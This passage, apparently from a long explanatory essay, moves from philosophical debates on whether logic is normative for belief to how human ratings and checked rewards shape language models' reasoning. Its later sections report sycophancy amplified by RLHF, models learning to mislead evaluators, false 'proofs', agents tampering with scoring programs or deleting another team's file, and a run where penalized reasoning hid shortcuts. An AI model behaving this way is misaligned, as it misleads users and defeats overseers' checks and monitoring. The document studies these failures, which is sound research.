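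For Marta's book, the uncertainties add up to 300 × 0.01, which is 3. No uncertainty can be greater than 1, so the rule sets no limit here, and she may give the conjunction a credence of 5 per cent. The rule rightly stops setting a limit at 100 such claims. In a raffle with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket is 99 per cent likely to lose, but it is certain that they won't all lose.

Field's rule also shows that the villagers' inference to rain is not valid. On a wet morning, they can be certain that the road is wet and that, if it rained, the road is wet. A valid argument from these premises would leave no uncertainty about its conclusion. But it rained on only 20 of the 50 wet mornings, so their uncertainty about rain should be 0.6.

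Here truth-preservation yields a norm that doesn't depend on the village's approval. Credences that break Field's rule also break the laws of probability, so by the accuracy argument some other set of credences would be closer to the truth whatever the facts were. But the rule is demanding, because it requires everyone to be certain of every logical truth, however complicated. A logical truth follows from no premises, so the sum of the premises' uncertainties is 0.

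### Guiding, evaluating and blaming

Steinberger thinks this debate stalled because its participants did not distinguish three kinds of norm: directives for guiding people, evaluations of their beliefs, and appraisals of the people themselves. A bridge principle may suit one of these purposes but not another.

People must be able to follow a directive, so the cases about trivial consequences, enormous proofs and Marta's preface all count against a strict one. Field's rule would also make a poor directive, because few people know their credences to two decimal places. Steinberger suggests that when you think your beliefs imply something, you have a reason to respect the implication. That reason is nearly decisive when you are considering three or four beliefs, but other reasons can outweigh it when you are considering a whole book.

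An evaluation doesn't have to be something people can follow. A scientific theory that contains a contradiction is defective even if nobody could have been expected to find it. So the enormous proof is no objection to an evaluation. Steinberger argues that the preface paradox isn't one either, because the standard for each belief is then truth rather than good evidence. By that standard, Marta's few false claims were already incorrect, though she couldn't tell which they were.

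How strictly we should judge a person's reasoning depends on what we can reasonably expect of them. A logic teacher may fault a student for missing a step the student knows enough to find, but not for failing an exercise that uses methods the class hasn't covered.

Harman and Field may both be right, because Harman was asking about directives and Field, in his later work, about evaluations. Logic might provide no rules for how people should revise their beliefs and still provide a standard by which those beliefs fall short. According to Steinberger, MacFarlane wavers between evaluation and appraisal.

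The truth account works best for evaluations. Whether a step can lead from truth to falsehood doesn't depend on how clever the reasoner is or what her neighbours expect of her. The approval account is more convincing about appraisals, because no law of logic determines how much logic a baker should know, and a village may reasonably expect less of him than a university expects of a logician. The coordination account explains why a community would teach directives that people with ordinary memories can follow and that mostly lead them to the truth. It also explains why people make appraisals. Steinberger notes that someone who reasons conscientiously is generally a trustworthy source, so it is useful to know whether a neighbour's mistake came from carelessness or bad luck.

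### Whether logic is normative at all

In "Logic Isn't Normative" (2020), Gillian Russell argues that logic has no norms of its own. It describes what follows from what, and it has consequences for how people ought to think only when we combine it with norms from elsewhere. Chemistry can have such consequences too. If a mushroom contains a deadly poison, and you ought not to poison your guests, then you ought not to serve it to them, but the norm against poisoning guests isn't part of chemistry.

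A truth account can accept Russell's view, which is close to Frege's remark that the laws of physics also yield prescriptions. The account gets its standard from the aim of belief, or from the value people place on truth, and needs logic only to determine which steps meet that standard. But if Russell is right, truth-preservation does not yield a norm by itself, and any argument from "this form is valid" to "you ought to reason this way" has an unstated premise about truth.

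Field connects validity and norms more closely. He considers the dispute between classical logicians and intuitionists over Peirce's Law. Both sides agree that the law is valid in classical logic and invalid in intuitionistic logic, so they must disagree about something other than validity in a particular system. Field doesn't think that defining validity as necessary truth-preservation captures the dispute either. On his view, to regard an argument as valid is, roughly, to accept a constraint against fully believing its premises without fully believing its conclusion, so the two sides disagree about which constraints to accept.

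His paper "Truth and the Unprovability of Consistency" (2006) adds a technical reason for doubting the usual definition. If a mathematical theory could prove that all its axioms are true and that all its rules preserve truth, it could also prove that all its theorems are true, and therefore that it contains no contradiction. But Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Field concludes that people can rely on rules, and call them valid, without being committed to the general claim that those rules preserve truth.

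This is a serious problem for a completely general definition of validity. But it gives no reason to suspect that modus ponens will take anyone from true premises about rain to a false conclusion, because the problem arises only when people apply the word "true" to every sentence of their own language, including sentences like "This sentence is false".

One difficulty with Field's constraint is that it doesn't apply only to logic. Nobody should believe that Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son without believing that Peter and Greg are cousins, yet many logicians don't call that argument valid. We also still need grounds for accepting one constraint rather than another. Field judges norms by how well they promote people's goals in forming beliefs, and he doubts that one set of norms is always best. Like Dogramaci's view, this leaves a community some choice among logics, but only among those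 that serve its goals.

### Sacrificing one belief for others

Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, argues against inferring from the aim of truth that people should believe whatever gets them the most truth overall. He argues that this rule has unacceptable results even for a single person, without the trade-offs across a community that Gélineau described.

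Berker's main example is a scientist who has thought hard about God's existence and concluded that there is no God. A religious organisation would pay for her research, but it funds only believers, and she is too bad a liar to pretend. If she could bring herself to believe in God, the grant would lead her to many true beliefs about important matters. She would gain far more truth than she lost, but Berker takes it as obvious that her belief in God would be unjustified. Critics of utilitarianism complain that it ignores the separateness of persons when it allows a doctor to kill one patient and use his organs to save five. Berker makes a parallel complaint that theories which add up true beliefs ignore the separateness of propositions.

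Counting only the beliefs that a person has now would make the scientist's future discoveries irrelevant. Berker replies that thinking takes time, and that someone who works on a problem for ten minutes wants the right answer at the end of them. Trade-offs can also occur at a single moment. Suppose three claims seem equally plausible, and a friend who knows the answer says that exactly one is false. Someone who gives up on finding the false one and believes all three has two true beliefs and one false one. On a simple count of true and false beliefs, she does better than someone with no opinion, even though she knows that the three claims can't all be true.

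Another repair is to judge the method that produced a belief instead of the belief's effects. Berker gives the counterexample of someone who, whenever they consider a whole number, believes it isn't prime. This method is right about 832 of the numbers up to 1,000, since only 168 are prime, and it does even better with larger numbers. But someone who used it to conclude that 7 isn't prime wouldn't be justified.

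Gélineau, who rejects accounts based on usefulness to communities, defends the aim of truth against Berker. He argues that Berker's objection treats true beliefs as goods to accumulate, as utilitarians treat pleasure. He thinks philosophers should use the "epistemic value" of true belief only as a placeholder for whatever the norms of belief are directed at. Someone with no use for a toaster needn't care about owning one that works, but if he acquires one, he should prefer it to work. In the same way, truth can be the standard for a belief that wasn't worth having.

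We can then ask whether the person formed each belief in a way that was likely to make that particular belief true. The scientist didn't, and her later discoveries can't make up for that because they have no bearing on the question.

Gélineau thinks the example about primes instead raises the problem of how finely to describe a method. He doubts that anyone has a mental process that serves only to form beliefs about primes. He also points out that the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who developed the best-known theory of this kind, held that a belief is not justified if another reliable method was available and would have given a different answer. Trying to divide 7 by smaller numbers is such a method. The problem of describing methods is real, but it affects any theory that judges beliefs by how people form them.

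This reply seems right, at least for inference. Whether an inference is correct depends on how its premises bear on its conclusion, and the prospect of a grant has no bearing on whether God exists. If a correct inference is one that serves the aim of truth, as the truth account holds, that aim has to be the truth of the conclusion drawn, not the number of truths the reasoner believes.

### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

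Suppose it rained last night and Marta has no opinion about whether it did. Then it is true that it rained and true that Marta doesn't believe it rained. If people ought to believe all and only truths, she ought to believe both. But if she believed the first, the second would be false. Carr uses cases like this in *Against the Truth Norm* to argue against this norm, which is close to the demanding norm that Gabor defends.

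If Marta ought to believe whatever she would believe if she knew everything, as a defender might say, then she ought to believe several false things about herself. If she knew everything, she would know she was omniscient, so she ought now to believe that she is omniscient. She would also know how to cure cancer. If she would tell people, she ought now to believe that she is going to spread the cure, and if she would keep quiet, she ought to believe that she is strangely secretive. Carr argues that we can't avoid the problem by setting aside beliefs about beliefs, because whether someone is generous or secretive depends partly on what she believes and whether she shares it.

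Carr also considers the weaker norm that people ought not to have false beliefs. A person could satisfy it by believing nothing. If Marta had no false beliefs, "some of my beliefs are false" would be false, so the norm forbids her to believe what she sensibly admitted in her preface.

These are strong objections to norms about what a person's beliefs as a whole ought to be. Carr allows that true belief may still be valuable even if nobody ought to have all the true beliefs. The truth account can be limited to whether each belief a person actually has is correct. Marta's belief that she has no opinion about the rain is correct as long as she has none and incorrect once she forms one.

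But the puzzle does affect inference. Suppose Marta reasons from three premises: it rained; if it rained, the road is wet; and she has no opinion about whether the road is wet. She concludes that the road is wet and that she has no opinion about whether it is. The argument is valid, and its premises are all true when she begins. But once she believes the conclusion, she has an opinion about the road, so the conclusion is false. Validity guarantees that the conclusion is true whenever the premises are, but drawing this conclusion makes Marta's third premise false. She should believe that the road is wet and give up the third premise.

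## What models learn from human ratings and from checked answers

A community can enforce norms of reasoning without specifying exactly how good an inference is, but a company that trains a language model has to give each of the model's answers a numerical score, called a reward. Training then adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. The reward can come from people's ratings or from a test of correctness, such as a comparison with a known answer or a proof checker. Researchers have tried both and measured how well the models reason afterwards.

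### From pairs of answers to a reward

Training on human ratings, or RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), starts with a model that has already learned to predict text and imitate examples of good answers. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person chooses the better one. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, points out that people can tell which of two answers is better long before they can write the better one themselves. He says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, for example when comparing two models' poems about an optimistic goldfish. But raters also compare arguments about questions that do have right answers, and they may have little time to find the flaw in an argument.

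How a developer asks people to compare answers affects what they report. Anthropic's early research used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters had to favor one answer. Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares models, lets people declare a tie. According to Lambert, almost every developer then trains only on which answer was preferred.

People can't rate every answer that a model writes during training, so the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to the choices they have made. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Developers usually assume, following a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

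P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. If A scores 1 point higher it is 73 per cent, and if A scores 3 points higher it is 95 per cent. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that minimize the loss

L = −E[ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))],

where y_w is the answer a person preferred, y_l is the one they rejected, and E is the average over all the recorded comparisons. The loss is large when the reward model gives the rejected answer the higher score. Nothing in the formula depends on whether either answer is true, so truth can affect the reward only by affecting what people choose.

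The training program then adjusts the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the score were all that mattered, the model could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, give the usual formula, which in slightly simplified notation asks the program to maximize

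E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the starting model, π is the model in training, and β is the weight of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over π's answers. It is 0 if the two models give each answer with the same probability, and it grows as they diverge.

### How a small preference becomes a large one

Suppose that the starting model answers some question with a persuasive but invalid argument half the time and with a plainer, valid argument the other half. Raters prefer the invalid argument 60 per cent of the time. If the reward model scores it higher by d, the average loss is

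−0.6 ln σ(d) − 0.4 ln σ(−d).

This is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6, so d = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

Now let p be the probability that the trained model gives the invalid argument. Leaving out a constant, the program has to maximize

pd − β[p ln(p/0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.5)].

Setting the derivative to zero gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = d/β. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, the odds of the invalid argument are e^(d/0.1) = 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The model now gives the invalid argument more than 98 per cent of the time, although the raters were split 60 to 40.

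| Penalty weight β | Odds of the invalid argument | How often the model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98.3% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 to 1 | 99.97% |

If 60 per cent of raters had preferred the valid argument, the same calculation would give odds of 58 to 1 in its favour. The result also depends on the starting model. If 60 per cent preferred the invalid argument but the starting model gave it only 1 time in 100, training would multiply odds of 1 to 99 by 58, and the trained model would give the invalid argument about 37 per cent of the time.

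Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia analyse the general case in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). At the optimum, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A bad habit becomes more common exactly when the answers that show it have a higher average e^(r/β) than the others. Real training only approximates this optimum, but a developer can get a similar effect without further training by having the model write several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. In the example, at least one of four answers will be invalid 15 times out of 16, so users would see the invalid argument that often.

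Counting how many agreeing answers raters prefer to a correction doesn't always predict whether training will make a model agree with users more often. Suppose a user makes a mistake, and the starting model corrects it half the time, always in the same words. The other half of the time, it gives one of ten equally likely answers that agree with the user. Raters prefer nine of these to the correction 60 per cent of the time, but the tenth is so gushing that they prefer it only 1 per cent of the time. The gushing answer's reward is then ln 99, or about 4.6, below the correction's, while the other nine are 0.405 above. The ten rewards average about 0.09 below the correction's, so very light training would make the model agree slightly less often. But with a penalty weight of 0.1, the gushing answer almost disappears, each of the other nine becomes 58 times as likely relative to the correction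 as it was before training, and the model endorses the mistake 98 per cent of the time.

### Whether raters prefer agreement to truth

A model is sycophantic if it agrees with users when it should correct them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a cause in human ratings. They took pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, described each pair by 23 features, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had preferred. Other things being equal, people somewhat preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs, but they also preferred truthful answers. Ratings therefore reward both truth and agreement, which conflict when the user is wrong.

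Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models give higher scores to answers that endorse a user's mistake or to answers that correct it. They used factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer, as in "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or challenged the model's first answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the endorsements had the higher average reward. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, the model became more sycophantic on the questions where endorsements had the higher average reward, and less sycophantic on the rest.

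So on most questions, optimizing for the reward made the model more truthful. For the other questions, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. In the example with two arguments, a penalty of 0.405 for the invalid one would restore even odds. A developer can apply such a penalty only after learning from a source other than the ratings that the user is wrong.

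Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, argue that researchers have been too quick to blame raters. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic, so they had a language model judge both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Its verdicts matched those of human experts about 92 per cent of the time. In three collections of human preferences, they compared the answers that people chose with those they rejected:

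| Collection | Chosen answer agreed more | Equal | Chosen answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak, and they found much of it in cases where users were right. But a weak preference in the ratings can become a strong one in the model. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59 per cent of the time in both the Anthropic data and Chatbot Arena, close to the 60 per cent in the worked example. If a reward model learned only this preference from the Anthropic data, training with a penalty weight of 0.1 would shift the odds of the more agreeable answer from even to about 35 to 1. For Community Alignment, the odds would be less than 3 to 1. Real reward models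 also respond to many other qualities, so these odds are only a rough guide to how far training could go.

The collections also differ when users make mistaken claims about morals or relationships. The more agreeable answer won by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena but lost by 2.3 in Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena people vote on answers to their own prompts, while Community Alignment recruited raters in five countries to study diverse values. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that models trained on people's ratings of answers to their own questions would be more sycophantic, since a rater who holds a mistaken belief can't be expected to reward its correction. The results fit this conjecture, but the collections differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

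Many developers now have a language model do the rating, following written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched thousands of values for 20 that seemed likely to make such a judge reward sycophancy, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They then trained a small model twice, once with criteria that stressed one of these values and once with criteria that played it down. After 1,000 steps, the criteria that stressed the value produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than those that played it down. Values picked at random had effects in both directions, so the experiment shows that well-meant criteria can cause sycophancy, but not that they usually do.

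### Approval without correctness

Besides agreeing with the user, a model might win high ratings by making wrong answers look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn to do this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model answered a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In another, it wrote a program. Wen and colleagues knew which answers were correct because several people had worked on the questions without a time limit and each programming problem came with about 34 tests.

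The researchers trained models with three rewards. For the reading questions, they used two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who mostly checked programs by writing a few easy tests. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for judging correctly.

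| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers were rarely more correct. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they hadn't become careless. Faults in the arguments had become harder to spot. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, it was more consistent and relied on quotations taken out of context or invented statistics. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them.

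Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem was probably the gap between what the reward measured and what was correct, rather than the training method in general. The models were small even for 2024, and evaluators with more time might have caught more mistakes. But many of the ratings that developers use come from people who spend a minute or less on each comparison.

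### Proving what is false

A model faces the same choice between agreement and truth when a user asks it to prove a false theorem. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, took problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and used a language model to turn them into false but plausible statements. One problem was to find the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a certain hexagon, and the altered version was to prove that the difference is 40, which is false. A former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad checked and polished the results, leaving 501 false statements.

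The table shows how often some of the models accepted a false statement and wrote a "proof" of it. It splits the problems that required a proof from the start by whether the model could prove the original, true version.

| Model | All problems | Could prove the original | Could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.5% | 20.8% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.1% | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Grok 4 | 43.0% | 41.0% | 44.8% |
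| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.1% | 57.3% | 70.5% |

Lack of ability explains part of the problem, since most models accepted more false statements when the true original was too hard for them. But GPT-5 also "proved" about a fifth of the false statements whose originals it could prove.

Petrov and colleagues argue that the models defer to the user. When they asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite of each false statement, it tried to do so 97.7 per cent of the time. They conclude that the user's wording determines what the model argues for. The experiment supports that conclusion, but not the stronger claim that the model could tell which statement was false, because a model that tried to prove whatever it was given would behave the same way. In both cases, a user who asks for a proof of a false statement gets an argument that looks like a proof.

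Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement before proving it cut its sycophancy rate by 34.4 percentage points. Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 55.5 per cent to 32.1 per cent when it was warned about sycophancy and repeatedly checked its own work. Having Qwen3-4B write four answers and pick the best cut the rate by only 5.3 points. The four often included an honest answer, but the model often chose a false proof instead.

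*BrokenMath* shows that a model can do well on competition problems and still fail to notice that a problem has no solution. It doesn't show how much of this failure comes from human ratings, because developers trained the models in several ways at once.

### Rewards from checked answers

When a question has a known answer, a developer can reward the model for getting it right, regardless of what anyone thinks of the argument. Lambert mentions an intermediate method, in which a program pairs correct and incorrect solutions to a mathematics problem and always marks the correct one as preferred. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without preference data, and described the model in January 2025 together with its better-known successor, DeepSeek-R1.

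To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave a model mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with tests. The model wrote a group of attempts at each problem. A simple program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the tests, and gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, plus a small reward for setting out the reasoning in the required format. Training then made each attempt more or less likely according to

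(its reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, with right attempts marked 1 and wrong ones 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the average from each mark and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt a score of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem, so training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

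Nobody showed R1-Zero how to reason during this training, but its attempts grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Its success rate on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6 per cent to 71.0 per cent. DeepSeek had avoided learned reward models for this stage because a model may learn to get high scores from them without reasoning well. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and went back to rewards based on human preferences for requests that had no answer to check.

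A checkable reward is only as good as the check. Wen and colleagues scored programs mechanically, but on only two easy tests, and their model learned to write programs that passed easy tests. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software, have more opportunities to cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes tests of how often they do, which the safety company Gray Swan published in December 2026. Cheating included tampering with the program that scored the task and reaching the goal in a way that defeated its purpose. For instance, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of the scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

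A proof checker closes most of these loopholes in mathematics because it examines every step. Google DeepMind used one to train AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean. The system tried to prove or disprove a very large number of statements and learned from each proof that Lean accepted. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. A system trained this way gets no reward for agreeing with someone who believes a false theorem, since Lean won't accept a proof of it, but it can get one for disproving the theorem. It can still exploit errors in how people have stated a theorem in Lean.

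### Right answers from faulty steps

Most checkable rewards depend only on the final answer. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the same method turns 12/24 into 1/4, when the answer is 1/2. If a model did this, a program that compared final answers would give it full marks for 16/64, and training would make every step more likely, including the crossing out. Guessing causes the same problem. Suppose a model reasons soundly about 40 of 100 yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest. It will be right about 70 times, but about 30 of those right answers will be guesses.

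In "Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback" (2022), Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind measured how often solutions with a right answer contained a mistake in the reasoning. On a set of school math problems, the rate was 14.0 per cent in the best earlier results, and they reduced it to 3.4 per cent. Rewarding only final answers produced about as many right answers as rewarding the steps, but to get sound steps they needed people's judgements of the steps, or a reward model that had learned to imitate them.

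The difference is larger when a problem asks for a proof. In "Proof or Bluff?" (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and others had people grade models' full solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25 per cent of the marks and every other model less than 5 per cent, although some of the models were very good at competitions that ask only for a number. The models skipped steps that needed an argument, assumed things they hadn't proved, and almost always presented the result as a complete proof.

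One remedy is to grade each step. In "Let's Verify Step by Step" (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgements of single steps in solutions to mathematics problems, and used them to train a reward model to estimate the chance that each step was correct. A solution's score was the product of these chances. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, but changing one to 0.1 lowers the score to 0.08, so one bad step gives a solution a low score even if the other steps are sound. For each test problem, a model wrote 1,860 solutions. Choosing the one with the highest score gave the right answer 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for a reward model trained only on final answers and 69.6 per cent for taking the most common answer.

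These judgements of steps are also human ratings, but the raters were asked only whether a step was correct, not which of two answers they preferred. Someone can often settle whether a step is correct by redoing it.

DeepSeek extended the idea to whole proofs with DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, eight months after the results in "Proof or Bluff?". It trained one model to find faults in proofs and give marks that matched those of human experts. Because this model could give the right mark while inventing faults, DeepSeek trained a second model to check that the faults were real. It then rewarded a third for writing proofs that earned high marks and for assessing its own proofs accurately. With a lot of computing time for each problem, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

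### Penalizing what a model writes about its shortcuts

Punishing a model for writing that it is about to take a shortcut may not stop it from taking shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words connected with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

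Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and left 112 of them unmentioned in its reasoning. If the total rose by 26 per cent to 1,260, then 459 would be unmentioned at the end, and someone relying on the reasoning would miss about four times as many as before. The penalty had changed the model's written reasoning much more than its behaviour.

The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any released model. One run also can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. But in a similar run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty is therefore probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the first run.

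The result isn't an argument against grading the steps of a proof. A proof contains everything that is supposed to support its conclusion, so if a model leaves out a faulty step, the grader will find a gap. By contrast, a model's solution to a task can work, or cheat, whether or not the model's notes describe it. Google's run penalized the description, so the model could avoid the penalty by describing less.

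### Proof and other reasoning at the end of 2026

AI has advanced fastest in mathematics. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. They could also find mistakes that specialists had missed and translate very long human proofs into a form that Lean can check, as Axiom's agents did with the classification of finite simple groups. To accept a proof checked this way, people need only agree on what the theorem states and trust the checker, without having to be persuaded by the model's argument.

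Most reasoning has no such checker. A program can compare a historian's dates with the records, but it can't confirm that her evidence supports her explanation of a war, and most questions about what someone should do have no known answer. Developers still rely on ratings from people or other models for this kind of reasoning.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages they had written, in which a user makes a claim about facts, morals, their own character, their own work or the nature of AI, and seeks agreement that the claim doesn't deserve. Each message was presented with and without a profile of the user, like one a personal assistant might store. Placing the profile just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, although the profile added no support for the claims. Adding a long analytical text on an unrelated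 subject slightly lowered the rate, so the extra length didn't cause the increase.

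## Whether models trained on ratings need a standard of truth

Bhattacharjee and colleagues could call some of the models' agreement inappropriate only because they judged the users' claims by something other than the users' approval. Developers often have only that approval to judge by. Someone who holds the approval account could say that developers need nothing more. Others think that ratings are at best evidence of correctness, and that developers need a standard of truth to say when the raters are wrong.

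### Ratings as sanctions

Arai and Tsugawa come closest to applying the approval account to models. They treat a low rating as a sanction in Brandom's sense, so a model ought to produce the sentences that raters prefer. They call this a consensus theory of truth, on which truth arises in the exchange between a model and the people who talk to it. They extend it to models that rate each other's answers without people.

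Arai and Tsugawa conclude that "true" would have no use for a language model that has only received text if the word meant agreement with the facts, and that truth must instead be a public matter between speakers. They argue that such a model has no senses and depends on its training text, its ratings and its users' messages, all of which people can change. If someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-coloured", the model would probably come to believe it. If raters kept marking down ethical answers, the model would probably start giving unethical ones.

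The apple example better supports the opposite conclusion. Arai and Tsugawa say that people can distort the truths that reach a model, which would be impossible if whatever people fed to the model became true. If people fed it the wrong color for apples, apples would still be red, and a shopper who asked the model about them would get a false answer. The example shows that people can determine what a model says, but, as with Kripke's account of addition, it takes a further premise to show that they determine what is correct.

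The theory also gives raters more authority than Brandom gives anyone. He holds that no perspective is final, not even that of a whole community, and a model's raters are a small and often hurried part of one. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge a related tension with Brandom, who thinks the world has a conceptual structure independent of us. They side with Habermas, who criticised him for this view.

### What a rating is for

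In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters, called extension, evidence and authority. In extension, raters try to answer as the designers would. OpenAI described its training of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in this way in 2022, and it tended to reject prospective raters who agreed with its researchers less than 75 per cent of the time. Raters who supply evidence tell the designers something they don't know. In the same year, Anthropic let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. Raters with authority count because of who they are, like the members of a legislature. Coyne doubts that a lone rater could have this authority but thinks a random and representative group might, if the developer agrees to be bound by it.

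When raters disagree, the right way to treat the disagreement depends on what their job is. Suppose 7 out of 10 say an answer is acceptable. If they were judging whether a dose of medicine is safe, some of them are mistaken, and following the majority may be a sensible way to reduce error. If they were judging whether a joke would offend people, the 7-to-3 split is the result, and recording only "acceptable" would lose most of that information. Dropping the three dissenters because the designers disagree with them makes sense only if the raters are there to stand in for the designers.

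Coyne would choose between the jobs by asking what kind of standard applies to a question. Whether a dose is safe doesn't depend on what anyone believes, so raters can only give evidence about it. Whether something is offensive depends on what a community believes or values, and raters can give evidence of that too. Where reasonable people keep disagreeing and no standard settles the question, developers can use their own judgement or give a representative group the authority to decide.

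On the truth account, ratings are evidence of whether an argument is valid but don't make it valid, just as opinions about a dose don't make it safe. Goodman's version of the approval account would also treat ratings as evidence, because it gives authority to a community's whole practice, after its rules and inferences have been adjusted to fit each other, rather than to a rater's quick verdict. On either account, raters can't make an invalid argument valid by preferring it.

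Developers often leave the raters' job unclear. OpenAI asked its raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater might not know whether to apply company policy, her own judgement or the community's. If she then prefers one argument to another, the developer can't tell whether she found it more truthful or thought the company would like it better.

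### Whether the model itself is at fault

A model that produces an invalid argument may be no more irrational than a dictionary with a misprint. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that this depends on how developers trained the model. They discuss coherence norms, which forbid contradictory beliefs and degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. These norms apply to beliefs because beliefs aim at truth.

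Pre-training teaches a model to predict how text continues. The model's internal states may represent the world, but a false representation serves its purpose if it improves the predictions. People's writing is also full of contradictions, so a model that reproduces them is doing what it was trained to do. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that coherence norms don't apply to a model that is only pre-trained, but do apply once developers have fine-tuned it for truthfulness, because its states are then supposed to be true.

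To measure a model's credence in p, they look at how it would answer "Is it the case that p?" Let a be the total probability of answers that amount to yes, and d the total probability of answers that amount to no. Then

credence in p = a / (a + d).

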